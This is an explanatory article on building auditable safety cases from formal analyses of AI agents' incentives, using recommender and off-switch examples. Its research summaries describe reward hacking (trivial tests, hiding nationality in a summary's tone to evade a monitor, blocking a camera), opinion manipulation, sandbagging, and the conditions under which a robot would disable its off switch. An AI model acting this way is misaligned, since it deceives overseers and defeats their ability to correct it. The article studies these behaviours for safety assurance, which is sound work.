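# Turning formal analyses of AI agents' incentives into auditable safety cases

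## What a safety case is and what an incentive analysis proves

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways in Britain have written them for decades, and regulators or independent assessors look for flaws in them. An incentive analysis, which comes from artificial intelligence research, is a mathematical derivation of what an agent would gain by influencing or responding to some part of its surroundings, given a model of the agent's situation and of the objective it maximises. Researchers use these analyses to work out, for example, whether an AI system would gain by manipulating its users or resisting shutdown.

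Anthropic and Google DeepMind both build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that both companies have written safety cases into their safety policies. A proof that an agent gains nothing by some harmful act looks like the sort of evidence these safety cases need, but how strongly it supports them depends on the rest of the argument.

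### Where safety cases came from

The nuclear industry was the first to have safety cases. The Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced site licences and with them the duty to produce a safety case (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, a review of practice in six industries). Other industries followed, usually after fatal accidents. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 led to a public inquiry under Lord Cullen and then to a safety case requirement for the whole offshore industry. A requirement for the railways followed in 1994, during privatisation and a few years after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham accident. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of its procurement standard in 1996.

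A change in how Britain regulates lay behind this spread. Prescriptive regulators list technical requirements that the operator must show it has met, whereas goal-setting regulators state the outcome they want and leave the operator to choose the means and argue that they suffice. Most conditions on a British nuclear licence are goal-setting, according to the *Technical Inspection Guide* of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Critics of prescription had complained that operators could comply with every rule without understanding their own risks, and that fixed rules held back industries where the technology kept changing. The second complaint explains much of the appeal of goal-setting regulation for AI. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, also stress that the burden of proof is on the developer, with reviewers presuming the system unsafe until the developer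 argues convincingly that it is safe.

Giving operators more freedom makes more work for reviewers. Sujan and colleagues found that many sectors had only vague criteria for accepting a safety case, and that regulators often lacked people who could judge one. They also found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases prevents more accidents than regulation without them. Industries adopted the method because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. The airborne side of civil aviation has extremely low accident rates and does not require safety cases for certification. Eight years later, Buhl and colleagues still found little empirical evidence for the method, although most practitioners consider it effective. Its main merit for AI is therefore that it forces developers to spell out their reasoning.

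ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors, gives the current British definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. That life runs from early design to the years after decommissioning. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR's June announcement of the guide, describes it as a replacement for two older guides and part of an effort to make safety cases practical documents again, which operators use to run their plants rather than write mainly to satisfy the regulator. Cullen made much the same point in 1990.

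### The parts of the argument

An office manager who wants to show that the electric kettle in the staff kitchen is safe enough for everyday use could set out the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British industry body, maintains its definition, and the club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) lists six core elements.

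| GSN element | What it holds | In the kettle's case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, written as a full sentence | The kettle is safe enough for everyday use in the staff kitchen |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | Deal with each hazard in turn |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | Record of ten boil-dry tests; electrical inspection certificate |
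| Context | Information that fixes the scope of a claim | This model of kettle, this kitchen, adult users |
| Assumption | A statement left without support on purpose | Nobody brings small children into the kitchen |
| Justification | The reason for including a goal or choosing a strategy | The manufacturer's manual sorts its warnings by hazard |

Three smaller goals support the top goal: the kettle will not start a fire if it boils dry, will not give anyone a shock, and will not scald anyone who pours from it normally. Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads connect goals and strategies to their context, assumptions and justifications. An assumption attached to the top goal applies to everything below it, so the presence of a toddler in the kitchen would put the whole kettle argument in doubt. SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN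 does not establish that the argument is true.

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) can present the same safety case with fewer shapes. The claim is that the kettle will not start a fire, and the evidence is the record of the boil-dry tests. The manager connects them with an argument that the switch cuts the power before the element overheats, as it did in all ten tests. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a CAE claim is a GSN goal, and a CAE argument serves the same purpose as a GSN strategy. Bloomfield and Rushby's more demanding version of CAE also includes side claims, which supply extra premises, and defeaters, which record doubts. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) gives the full list of building blocks.

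Three sub-claims about fire, shock and scalding do not entail that the kettle is safe, because there may be a fourth hazard. Adding the side claim "these are the only serious hazards" makes the step deductive, meaning that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step in a finished case to have this form, because any gap in the reasoning then becomes a definite statement that somebody has to support. Until the evidence is available, they suggest a placeholder side claim saying that something is missing. ONR tells its inspectors not to insist on any notation, provided they can follow the logic from claim to evidence.

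### Hazard, risk and how much is enough

OPSS, the British government's product safety office, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". Boiling water is a hazard. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be (Science in Parliament, 2025). Residual risk is what remains after the controls are in place. For example, someone may still scald a hand even though the kettle has a cut-off switch. A named person must then accept the residual risk or reduce it further.

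British law requires operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The statutory phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" means the same thing, according to *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case that followed an employee's death. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer would have to fit a £3 clip that stops people from pulling the kettle off the worktop by its cord, but probably not a £2,000 plumbed-in boiler that would prevent one minor scald in ten years.

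Sujan and colleagues describe how British industries divide risks into three regions. A system with risks in the highest region may not be operated at all, while risks in the lowest need no further action. In the wide region between them, the operator may continue only while reducing the risk further is impracticable or its cost would be grossly disproportionate. Critics argue that this rule treats some preventable deaths as acceptable. A strong example for them is Britain's decision not to fit automatic train protection across its rail network, after British Rail calculated that the costs far outweighed the benefits.

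ALARP sets no numerical limit on risk. By contrast, the illustrative AI safety case in Buhl and colleagues requires the system to have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Both standards require some estimate of how likely harm is.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step in the argument, might be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt philosophers' distinction between two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as the electrical certificate turning out to be for last year's kettle. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a scorch mark on the worktop.

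They also give a way to weigh evidence that exposes the undercutting kind. Let c be the claim and e the evidence. One measure, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose a sound switch would pass the manager's ten tests 95% of the time and a faulty one 5% of the time. The measure comes to 0.9, near its maximum of 1. Last year's certificate would be in the drawer whether or not this year's switch works, so its two probabilities are equal and the measure is zero. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend putting in actual numbers. A rough judgement of low, medium or high is usually enough to show that a document proves nothing about the claim above it.

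Once someone raises a defeater, the people making the case must answer it. They can show that the doubt is mistaken, or change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. If they cannot remove the doubt, they may examine it and knowingly accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to a doubt about timing in the claim that incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, reviewers who accept the doubt set it aside and weigh the remaining evidence. That seems too generous here, because the remaining evidence supports only detection at some point, not within a day.

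### What an incentive analysis is about

The standard tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows represent causal influence and never form a loop. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses three types of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices. Utility nodes are the quantities it tries to maximise, and no arrows lead out of them. Structure nodes are everything else in the situation, including chance events and facts the agent cannot see.

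One of their examples is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The predicted grade is the decision, and the accuracy of the prediction is the utility. Race, gender, high school, quality of education and the actual grade are structure nodes. In this invented population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and the quality of education affects the actual grade. Gender affects none of these. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school.

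A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into a decision. It is optimal if no other policy yields higher expected utility. A variable has a "response incentive" if, under every optimal policy, some change in the variable would change the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove from the arrows alone that the grade predictor can have a response incentive on race, through the high school, but cannot have one on gender.

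A response incentive on gender exists only if every optimal policy responds to gender, so ruling one out shows only that at least one optimal policy ignores gender. Another optimal policy may still use it, for instance to break ties between two equally good predictions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor could treat applicants differently by gender even though doing so would not improve its performance. They add that the method cannot compare the strength of different incentives. It also gives no probability of harm, so an incentive theorem cannot by itself show that a risk is within a numerical limit or is ALARP.

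A trained neural network differs from an optimal policy. The network is a large collection of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, step by step, until the outputs scored well on the training data. The definition of an optimal policy does not involve training. The network may fall short of the optimum, or it may have learned a behaviour that scored well in training for reasons missing from the diagram. Evidence about the network is therefore needed to support the claim that it will not resist shutdown, even if an optimal agent would gain nothing by resisting. Everitt and colleagues offer their diagrams as a way to understand and predict the behaviour of trained systems, which is reasonable as long as someone then tests the predictions.

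### Four claims between a theorem and a safe system

This reference divides the path from theorem to safe use into four claims. The division is its own. The grade predictor can illustrate it, after a repair that Everitt and colleagues propose: take away the predictor's access to the high school, and no response incentive on race is possible. (In so small an example the repair is drastic, since it leaves the predictor with only gender to go on, and gender carries no information about grades.)

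- The formal claim is the statement proved in the model. For any system with the repaired diagram, some optimal predictor does not respond to race.
- The modelling claim is that the model matches the real training process and environment. Race has no route to the predictor's inputs that the diagram leaves out.
- The learning claim is that the trained system behaves as the agent in the theorem would. This particular predictor, as training left it, does not respond to race.
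- The deployment claim is that the conditions of the formal, modelling and learning claims still hold in actual use, next year as well as on the day of release.

A proof establishes the formal claim in a safety case but not the other claims. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard for such cases, calls an argument valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The mathematics establishes validity by showing that the conclusion follows from the diagram and from optimality. Soundness also depends on whether the diagram is accurate and the network is close to optimal, which are questions of fact.

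The measure of evidence leads to the same conclusion. Researchers could write the same proof whether training had produced a fair predictor or a biased one, so the proof has zero weight as evidence for the learning claim.

Each open claim can fail in a different way. The modelling claim requires somebody to know the causal relations, a limitation that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that many of these relations follow directly from how the designers build the agent and its objective, but warn that a sensitive attribute can get in through correlations nobody anticipated, as when an applicant's postcode reveals race. The learning claim can fail even with a perfect diagram, because the theorem guarantees only that some optimal predictor ignores race, and training may have found a different one. The deployment claim can fail if the admissions office adds a postcode field to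 next year's form and retrains the predictor on it. In the repaired diagram, race still has what Everitt and colleagues call value of information, meaning that a predictor that gained access to it would do better by using it. The new field would restore the incentive, even though the original proof would still be correct.

Uncertainty about the separate claims compounds. Suppose a reviewer is certain of the proof and gives each of the other three claims a 90% chance of being true, assuming the claims before it are true. The whole chain then holds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The remaining 27% is the probability that the theorem gives no reason to expect the predictor to treat everyone fairly. This differs from the probability of harm, because a predictor that the theorem doesn't cover may still treat everyone fairly.

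### What "auditable" demands

ISO/IEC/IEEE define an assurance case, a category that includes safety cases, as an "auditable artefact". This means an outsider must be able to trace each claim to its evidence and see what the authors assumed. ONR lists an ambiguous or hard-to-follow trail among the symptoms of a bad safety case. It also expects authors to identify their key assumptions, the basis for each, and how sensitive the conclusion is to them.

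The proof of an incentive theorem is easier to audit than the causal influence diagram it relies on, because a competent reader can check the proof line by line. The diagram's strongest assumptions are its missing arrows, each of which amounts to a claim that one thing has no direct effect on another. An auditor needs the reason for every missing arrow that the theorem relies on. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend developing models and theories separately from the main case, so that specialists can review them properly and other cases can reuse them, and this advice suits causal influence diagrams well.

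Some premises will remain neither proved nor fully tested. These residual assumptions belong in an assumption register, which lists each one's owner, the evidence so far, and the events that should prompt a review. An entry for the grade predictor might read: no input carries information about race; owner, the head of admissions data; evidence, a correlation check on the last three years of applicants; review if the application form changes. The events that prompt a review matter most for AI. ONR normally expects a full periodic review of a nuclear safety case at least every ten years, and on that schedule an AI model would be out of service long before its assumptions were reviewed again.

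Even with all of this in place, some of the evidence may be unobtainable for now. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. The open problems they list include how to word the top claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and whether future models might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform in tests. Sandbagging would undermine the learning claim most, because most of its evidence has to come from watching how the trained system behaves.

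## How a recommender system's incentive diagram becomes a safety argument

A response incentive concerns what an agent reacts to, but assessing manipulation or resistance to shutdown requires asking what the agent would gain by changing something. Everitt and colleagues ask this about a recommender system, a program that chooses which posts to show a user and aims to get as many clicks as possible. The designers want it to find posts that suit the user's interests. They do not want it to push the user towards more extreme opinions in order to exploit the fact that people with such opinions click more predictably.

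### The diagram and the definition

The diagram has five nodes. The user's original opinions influence a model of those opinions, and the recommender uses only that model to decide which post to show. The post and the original opinions determine the user's later opinions, and the post and the later opinions determine the clicks, which are the utility. A post can therefore get clicks either because the user likes it or because it changes the user's opinions in a way that leads to more clicking.

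An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it gains utility by influencing that variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants her students to do well in a test. The first condition is that she would benefit from setting the variable if she could do so by magic, which is true of both student illness and attendance. The second is that her decision can affect the variable. Putting the lecture online affects attendance but not illness, so she has a control incentive only on attendance. An earlier definition used only the first condition, with the odd result that a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when no move could bring that about.

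The formal version compares two expected utilities. Let o be what the agent observes, d some decision it could have made, and X(d) the value that the variable X would have taken under d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X set to X(d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

On the left side, X takes the value it would have if the agent had chosen d, while everything else follows from the decision the policy actually makes. If the two sides differ, the agent's decision affects its utility at least partly through X.

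Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In the recommender's diagram, the post affects later opinions, which affect clicks, so the criterion flags later opinions. It does not flag the original opinions or the model of them, because no path runs from the post to either.

The first half of the proof covers diagrams with no such path. In these, either the decision cannot reach X, so X takes the same value whatever the agent decides, or X cannot reach any utility node, so changing X does not affect the utility. In both cases the utility on the left equals the utility on the right for every setting of the background factors, so the averages are equal too. For the second half, given any diagram with such a path, Everitt and colleagues show how to choose functions and probabilities that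 make the two sides differ.

A path therefore means only that some system with this diagram has the incentive, and whether a given system has it depends on the actual numbers. A missing path is more informative because it rules out the incentive in every system with this diagram. The short half of the proof works for any policy, optimal or not, so this result is stronger than the one about gender in the grade predictor, where some optimal policies could still use gender.

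### Two posts and two objectives

To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose the recommender can open a user's session with a moderate post or a polarising one, and counts all the clicks the user makes in that session. The moderate post leads to 10 clicks and doesn't change the user's opinions. The polarising post shifts their opinions half the time, leading to 14 clicks when it does and 8 when it doesn't. Its average is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 14 = 11 clicks, so a recommender that maximises clicks shows the polarising post.

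If the user still sees the polarising post but has the opinions that the moderate post would have left, the average falls from 11 clicks to 8. Because the two values differ, the incentive exists under the definition, and 3 of the 11 clicks come from changing people's minds.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model estimates how often the user would click on each post if they still had their original opinions. The new diagram therefore has no arrow from the user's later opinions to the utility. The polarising post now scores 8, so the recommender chooses the moderate post, which scores 10. The score stays at 10 even if the user is given the opinions that the polarising post would have produced, so the two sides of the definition are equal and the incentive is gone. In this example, the site gets one fewer real click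 per session on average.

### The argument in full

The designers could present a reviewer with the top claim that the recommender is safe enough to choose posts for this site's adult users for the next six months, as far as manipulation of their political opinions is concerned. Four supporting claims follow.

| Claim | What it states here | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | In any system with the redesigned diagram, no policy gains predicted clicks by way of users' later opinions | The proof, and an independent check that no path in the diagram runs from the post through later opinions to the score |
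| Modelling | The real score depends on the post and the user's original opinions, and on nothing that happens to those opinions afterwards | Records of where the click model's training data came from; a reason for each missing arrow; retraining experiments with simulated users |
| Learning | The trained recommender chooses posts as an agent maximising that score would | Comparison with a twin that learned from real clicks; tests on pairs of posts that score the same but differ in how polarising they are |
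| Deployment | The score, the click model and the recommender's behaviour stay as tested for six months of live use | Controls on retraining; regular opinion surveys of users and of a comparison group that sees posts in date order |

These four claims do not entail the top claim. If they are true, the recommender gains nothing by shifting opinions and does not behave as if it did, but opinions could still shift as a side effect. To make the step deductive, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, the designers have to add a side claim that posts chosen without regard to their effect on opinions shift those opinions by less than an agreed limit.

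The argument then has at least six residual assumptions.

1. The click model's training data contain no clicks that a shift in opinion caused.
2. Training rewards each choice only for the current session's predicted clicks, so a post shown today earns nothing tomorrow.
3. Nobody chooses between versions of the recommender by their real clicks.
4. Where several posts have nearly equal scores, training has not left the recommender with a habit of picking the polarising one.
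5. Results from simulated users carry over to real ones.
6. The side claim about unintended shifts holds for this site's users and posts.

Each would get its own entry in the assumption register. The third is easy to overlook because it concerns the company's staff rather than the software. A manager who keeps whichever version gets the most real clicks gradually reintroduces the optimisation that the designers removed from training.

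### Checking the diagram against the system

The first assumption is a known weak point. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that the redesigned diagram fits two systems. In one, the click model estimates what users would click on if they still held their original opinions. In the other, engineers train the click model on past data from the site, as is common, and those data include clicks from people whose minds a post had changed. The click model then learns that polarising posts attract clicks, and the recommender learns this from the click model.

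With these invented numbers, if a fraction p of the data on the polarising post comes from users whose opinions had shifted, the click model predicts 8 + 6p clicks for that post. The safety argument fails when p is above 1/3, because the system then chooses the polarising post again. In raw data from the site, p would be 1/2 and the model would predict 11 clicks, which would remove the whole benefit of the redesign.

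Everitt and colleagues warned in their text that the prediction must leave out the effect of earlier posts, and suggested training the click model on posts offered one at a time. Even that would miss the effect of a single post that changes a user's mind before the user clicks on it. But the warning is not in the diagram, so a reviewer who checked only the diagram would approve both systems. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the example casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis in general.

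Kenton and colleagues offer a test as a remedy. They define an agent as a system that would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. A mouse that goes right because the cheese is usually there would learn to go left if experimenters moved the cheese. They give every variable in the diagram a second node for its mechanism, the rule that produces the variable from its causes. The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, lets the system adapt, and draws an arrow from it to any mechanism that changes in response. For most systems built by reinforcement learning, adapting means retraining, because the finished network's policy is frozen. Kenton and colleagues trust the incentive criterion only if every arrow leads into the mechanism of a decision. The contaminated recommender fails this condition because the way users react to posts affects how the score works.

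Engineers could train the click model and the recommender on simulated users whose opinions can shift, then train them again on otherwise identical users whose opinions never move. With raw data and the numbers above, the recommender shows the polarising post after the first run (11 against 10) and the moderate one after the second (10 against 8). With a clean click model, it shows the moderate post both times.

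Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, two of which are hard to meet here. The first is that the experimenter can set a variable's mechanism to any function of its causes. Nobody can dictate how real people react to posts, so the experiment uses simulated users, and someone then has to defend their realism. The second is that every agent responds optimally to each change. If training is too short for the recommender to find the polarising strategy, the result will look the same as if it had no incentive to find it. A result that shows no such incentive therefore supports the modelling claim only with separate evidence that the training was thorough.

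A diagram can also show the wrong agent. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a "critic" predicts the reward of each action and an "actor" takes the action with the highest prediction. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in 2019 that one could reasonably draw this design with the critic as the only agent and accuracy as its only goal. By the criterion, the critic then has no incentive to influence the outside world, although the two parts together work to raise the reward. Kenton and colleagues reply that the correct diagram has two agents, so the single-agent criterion does not apply. If the two are merged into one agent, the incentive reappears.

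The redesigned recommender also has one part that predicts clicks and another that picks what to show. If engineers keep updating the click model on live clicks, the two parts together may end up maximising real clicks, even though a diagram of the picking part alone has no path through later opinions. The deployment claim therefore has to cover updates to the click model as well as to the recommender.

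This work would still be necessary if the diagram were inferred automatically from data. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) warns that such methods often leave part of the graph undetermined and that their results are easy to overinterpret. It also argues that suggestions from AI assistants should not go directly into the graph as arrows.

### Influence without an incentive

If one of the invented numbers is changed so that the polarising post earns 12 clicks from users whose opinions do not shift, the redesigned recommender shows that post, because 12 is more than 10. Half the users' opinions then shift, the same share as under the original objective. This happens even though the recommender still has no incentive to influence later opinions, since no path runs through them to the score.

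*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) addresses this problem. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write down what one wants for it and easy to do harm by acting on it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The paper proposes a path-specific objective, which credits the agent only with effects of its action that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate the score, the designers replace users' real opinions with an estimate of what those opinions would have been under some default behaviour. They can get the estimate by simulating a default policy they trust, by applying a rule for how opinions normally change, or by freezing opinions at their starting point, as in Everitt and colleagues' redesign.

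In the simplest example, an agent is on its way to an ice cream. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and collects the 10. An agent whose score assumes that the person stays on the path takes the long way. If the person is already in the river for some other reason, this second agent takes the short path, so it still adapts to circumstances it had no incentive to create.

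Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it.

Users in their recommender simulation were not stable, because it assumed that they grew more interested in whatever they saw. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. It periodically replaced the worst-scoring recommenders with copies of the best, and the researchers applied the path-specific objective to the score used for this selection. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating default opinions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped the drift. Even a recommender that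 chose articles at random caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more, because they kept showing people the same topics.

The top claim therefore depends as much on the sixth assumption as on the theorem. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand competing pressures, but concede that stability seems hard to prove and is a matter of degree. The opinion surveys listed under the deployment claim would measure the total shift, whatever its cause. If the surveys are good, they support the top claim more directly than the incentive analysis does, and the analysis then mainly gives a reason to expect no sudden change between surveys.

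### Whether training follows the incentives

The learning claim needs experiments on trained systems, and the most relevant come from Google DeepMind. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) study reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Multi-step reward hacking requires a combination of at least two steps, such as weakening a test and then exploiting the weakness.

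MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to its immediate reward and all later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an approval score, which reflects how useful an overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use the path criterion to prove that an ordinary agent's action has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, the incentive covers only the current state and the two rewards attached to it, though the agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer.

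Everitt and colleagues' recommender has been described as a special case of MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). The second assumption in the safety argument also requires myopic training. Today's posts shape the opinions that count as "original" tomorrow, so a recommender trained on a month's total predicted clicks would again gain by shifting opinions.

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on programming problems. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests and then a program. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and for a program that passed them, but not for tests that covered the problem well. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems and evaluated it on 500, repeating the training with ten random seeds for each method. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to write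 a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program did sort the list. The MONA agent earned less training reward than the ordinary agent but did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second experiment the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached roughly that level in five runs. Ordinary training exceeded it because the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary.

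Both agents incurred almost no penalties from the monitor, less than 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, so a clean monitoring record could not show which agent was fair. The researchers told the two apart by changing only the nationality on each application, which sharply reduced the ordinary agent's reward but not the MONA agent's. The tests in the learning claim follow the same principle, using pairs of posts that differ only in how polarising they are.

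The third experiment used a toy four-by-four grid world in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want one box in the hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that DeepMind released. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera 91.5% of the time. After MONA training, it blocked the camera 0.0% of the time and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. The DeepMind researchers also started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and the agent stopped cheating. This is useful evidence for the learning claim because it means MONA did more than keep the agent from ever trying the hack.

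All three results agree with the theorem, but they come from small tasks that the researchers designed to produce hacking. In the programming task, they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. In a fourth experiment, a series of auctions, ordinary training should have taught two agents to collude because colluding paid better. The agents tried it but then went back to competitive bidding, which the researchers blame on their training set-up. Whatever the reason, the trained agents did not follow an incentive that was present, so one cannot assume that trained systems follow their incentives in general.

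In the loan task, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also undid the protection by basing approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model reached from the summary. The agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the hacking returned. Approval must reflect how good an action looks to the overseer and must not depend on what the action leads to, much as the recommender's score must not depend on what a post does to opinions. The researchers claim no guarantee even with perfect optimisation, because a myopic agent can still take the first step of a hack if that step happens to score well by itself, as the polarising post did at 12 clicks.

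Heath's experiments replaced the grid world's ideal overseer with classifiers trained on examples. The best run had no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The absence of hacking in that run is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

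*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two sibling DeepSeek models on identical multi-step tasks with software tools. The one trained with reinforcement learning engaged in reward hacking substantially more often. The problem that MONA addresses therefore also arises in tasks more realistic than toy settings, but the comparison did not test MONA itself.

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as showing a single polarising post. The recommender's only protection against these is its click model, which is a kind of reward model, a learned scorer that stands in for what the designers want. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that when a language model trained against such a scorer alone, its scores kept rising while its results on a separate benchmark first improved and then declined. This happened both when it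 learned from single replies and when it learned from whole conversations. A recommender that trains for long enough may likewise find posts that the click model overrates, and some of those may be polarising. Before release, the designers should show the highest-scoring posts to a small group of real users and compare their clicks and opinions with what the click model predicted.

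## The off-switch game and the assumptions behind its shutdown theorem

The recommender's designers dealt with manipulation by changing the score so that the system gained nothing by shifting opinions. Shutdown is harder to handle this way, because almost any task goes better if the machine doing it stays on. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found that uncertainty might still give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. If a robot serves a human but doesn't know exactly what the human wants, it learns something useful when the human reaches for the switch. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people who try to correct it or turn it off.

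### The proof

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but has only a probability distribution over U. The human knows U and is rational, so they allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative.

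1. If the robot waits, good actions go ahead and bad ones don't. The result is U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is written max(U, 0).
2. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U, the result of acting at once. It is also at least 0, the result of switching off.
3. The same holds on average over the robot's beliefs, so E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0), and waiting is never the worse choice.
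4. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, waiting is strictly better. Acting at once would sometimes do harm that the human would have prevented, and switching off would sometimes give up a benefit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −15 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the human stops the action in the bad case. The robot gains 1.5 by leaving the switch alone, even though it is already 90% sure the action is good.

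The robot gains from waiting only because the human's choice is linked to U. If the robot thought the switch was triggered at random, waiting would only add a chance of losing a good action.

### How much human error the result tolerates

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

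0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 15 × e = 9 − 10.5e.

This falls to 7.5 when e is 1/7, or about 14%. If the human errs more often than that, the robot serves the human better by disabling the switch.

The threshold changes as the robot learns. Once the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.75 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.05e, so it stops deferring when e exceeds about 1.5%. An agent could pass a shutdown test in its first month and fail the same test after a year of learning about its user, without any change to its design. The deployment claim in a safety case would have to cover the effects of this learning.

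Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. As an extreme case, they describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say the car should not give the toddler a big red off switch. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ defers exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

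The invented action has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 7.5. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a limit of β = 3.75, whereas the original two outcomes, +10 and −15, give about 5.9. A reviewer who knows only the mean and standard deviation of the robot's beliefs therefore cannot tell whether it will defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that five statistics determine the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and an auditor could reasonably ask for all five.

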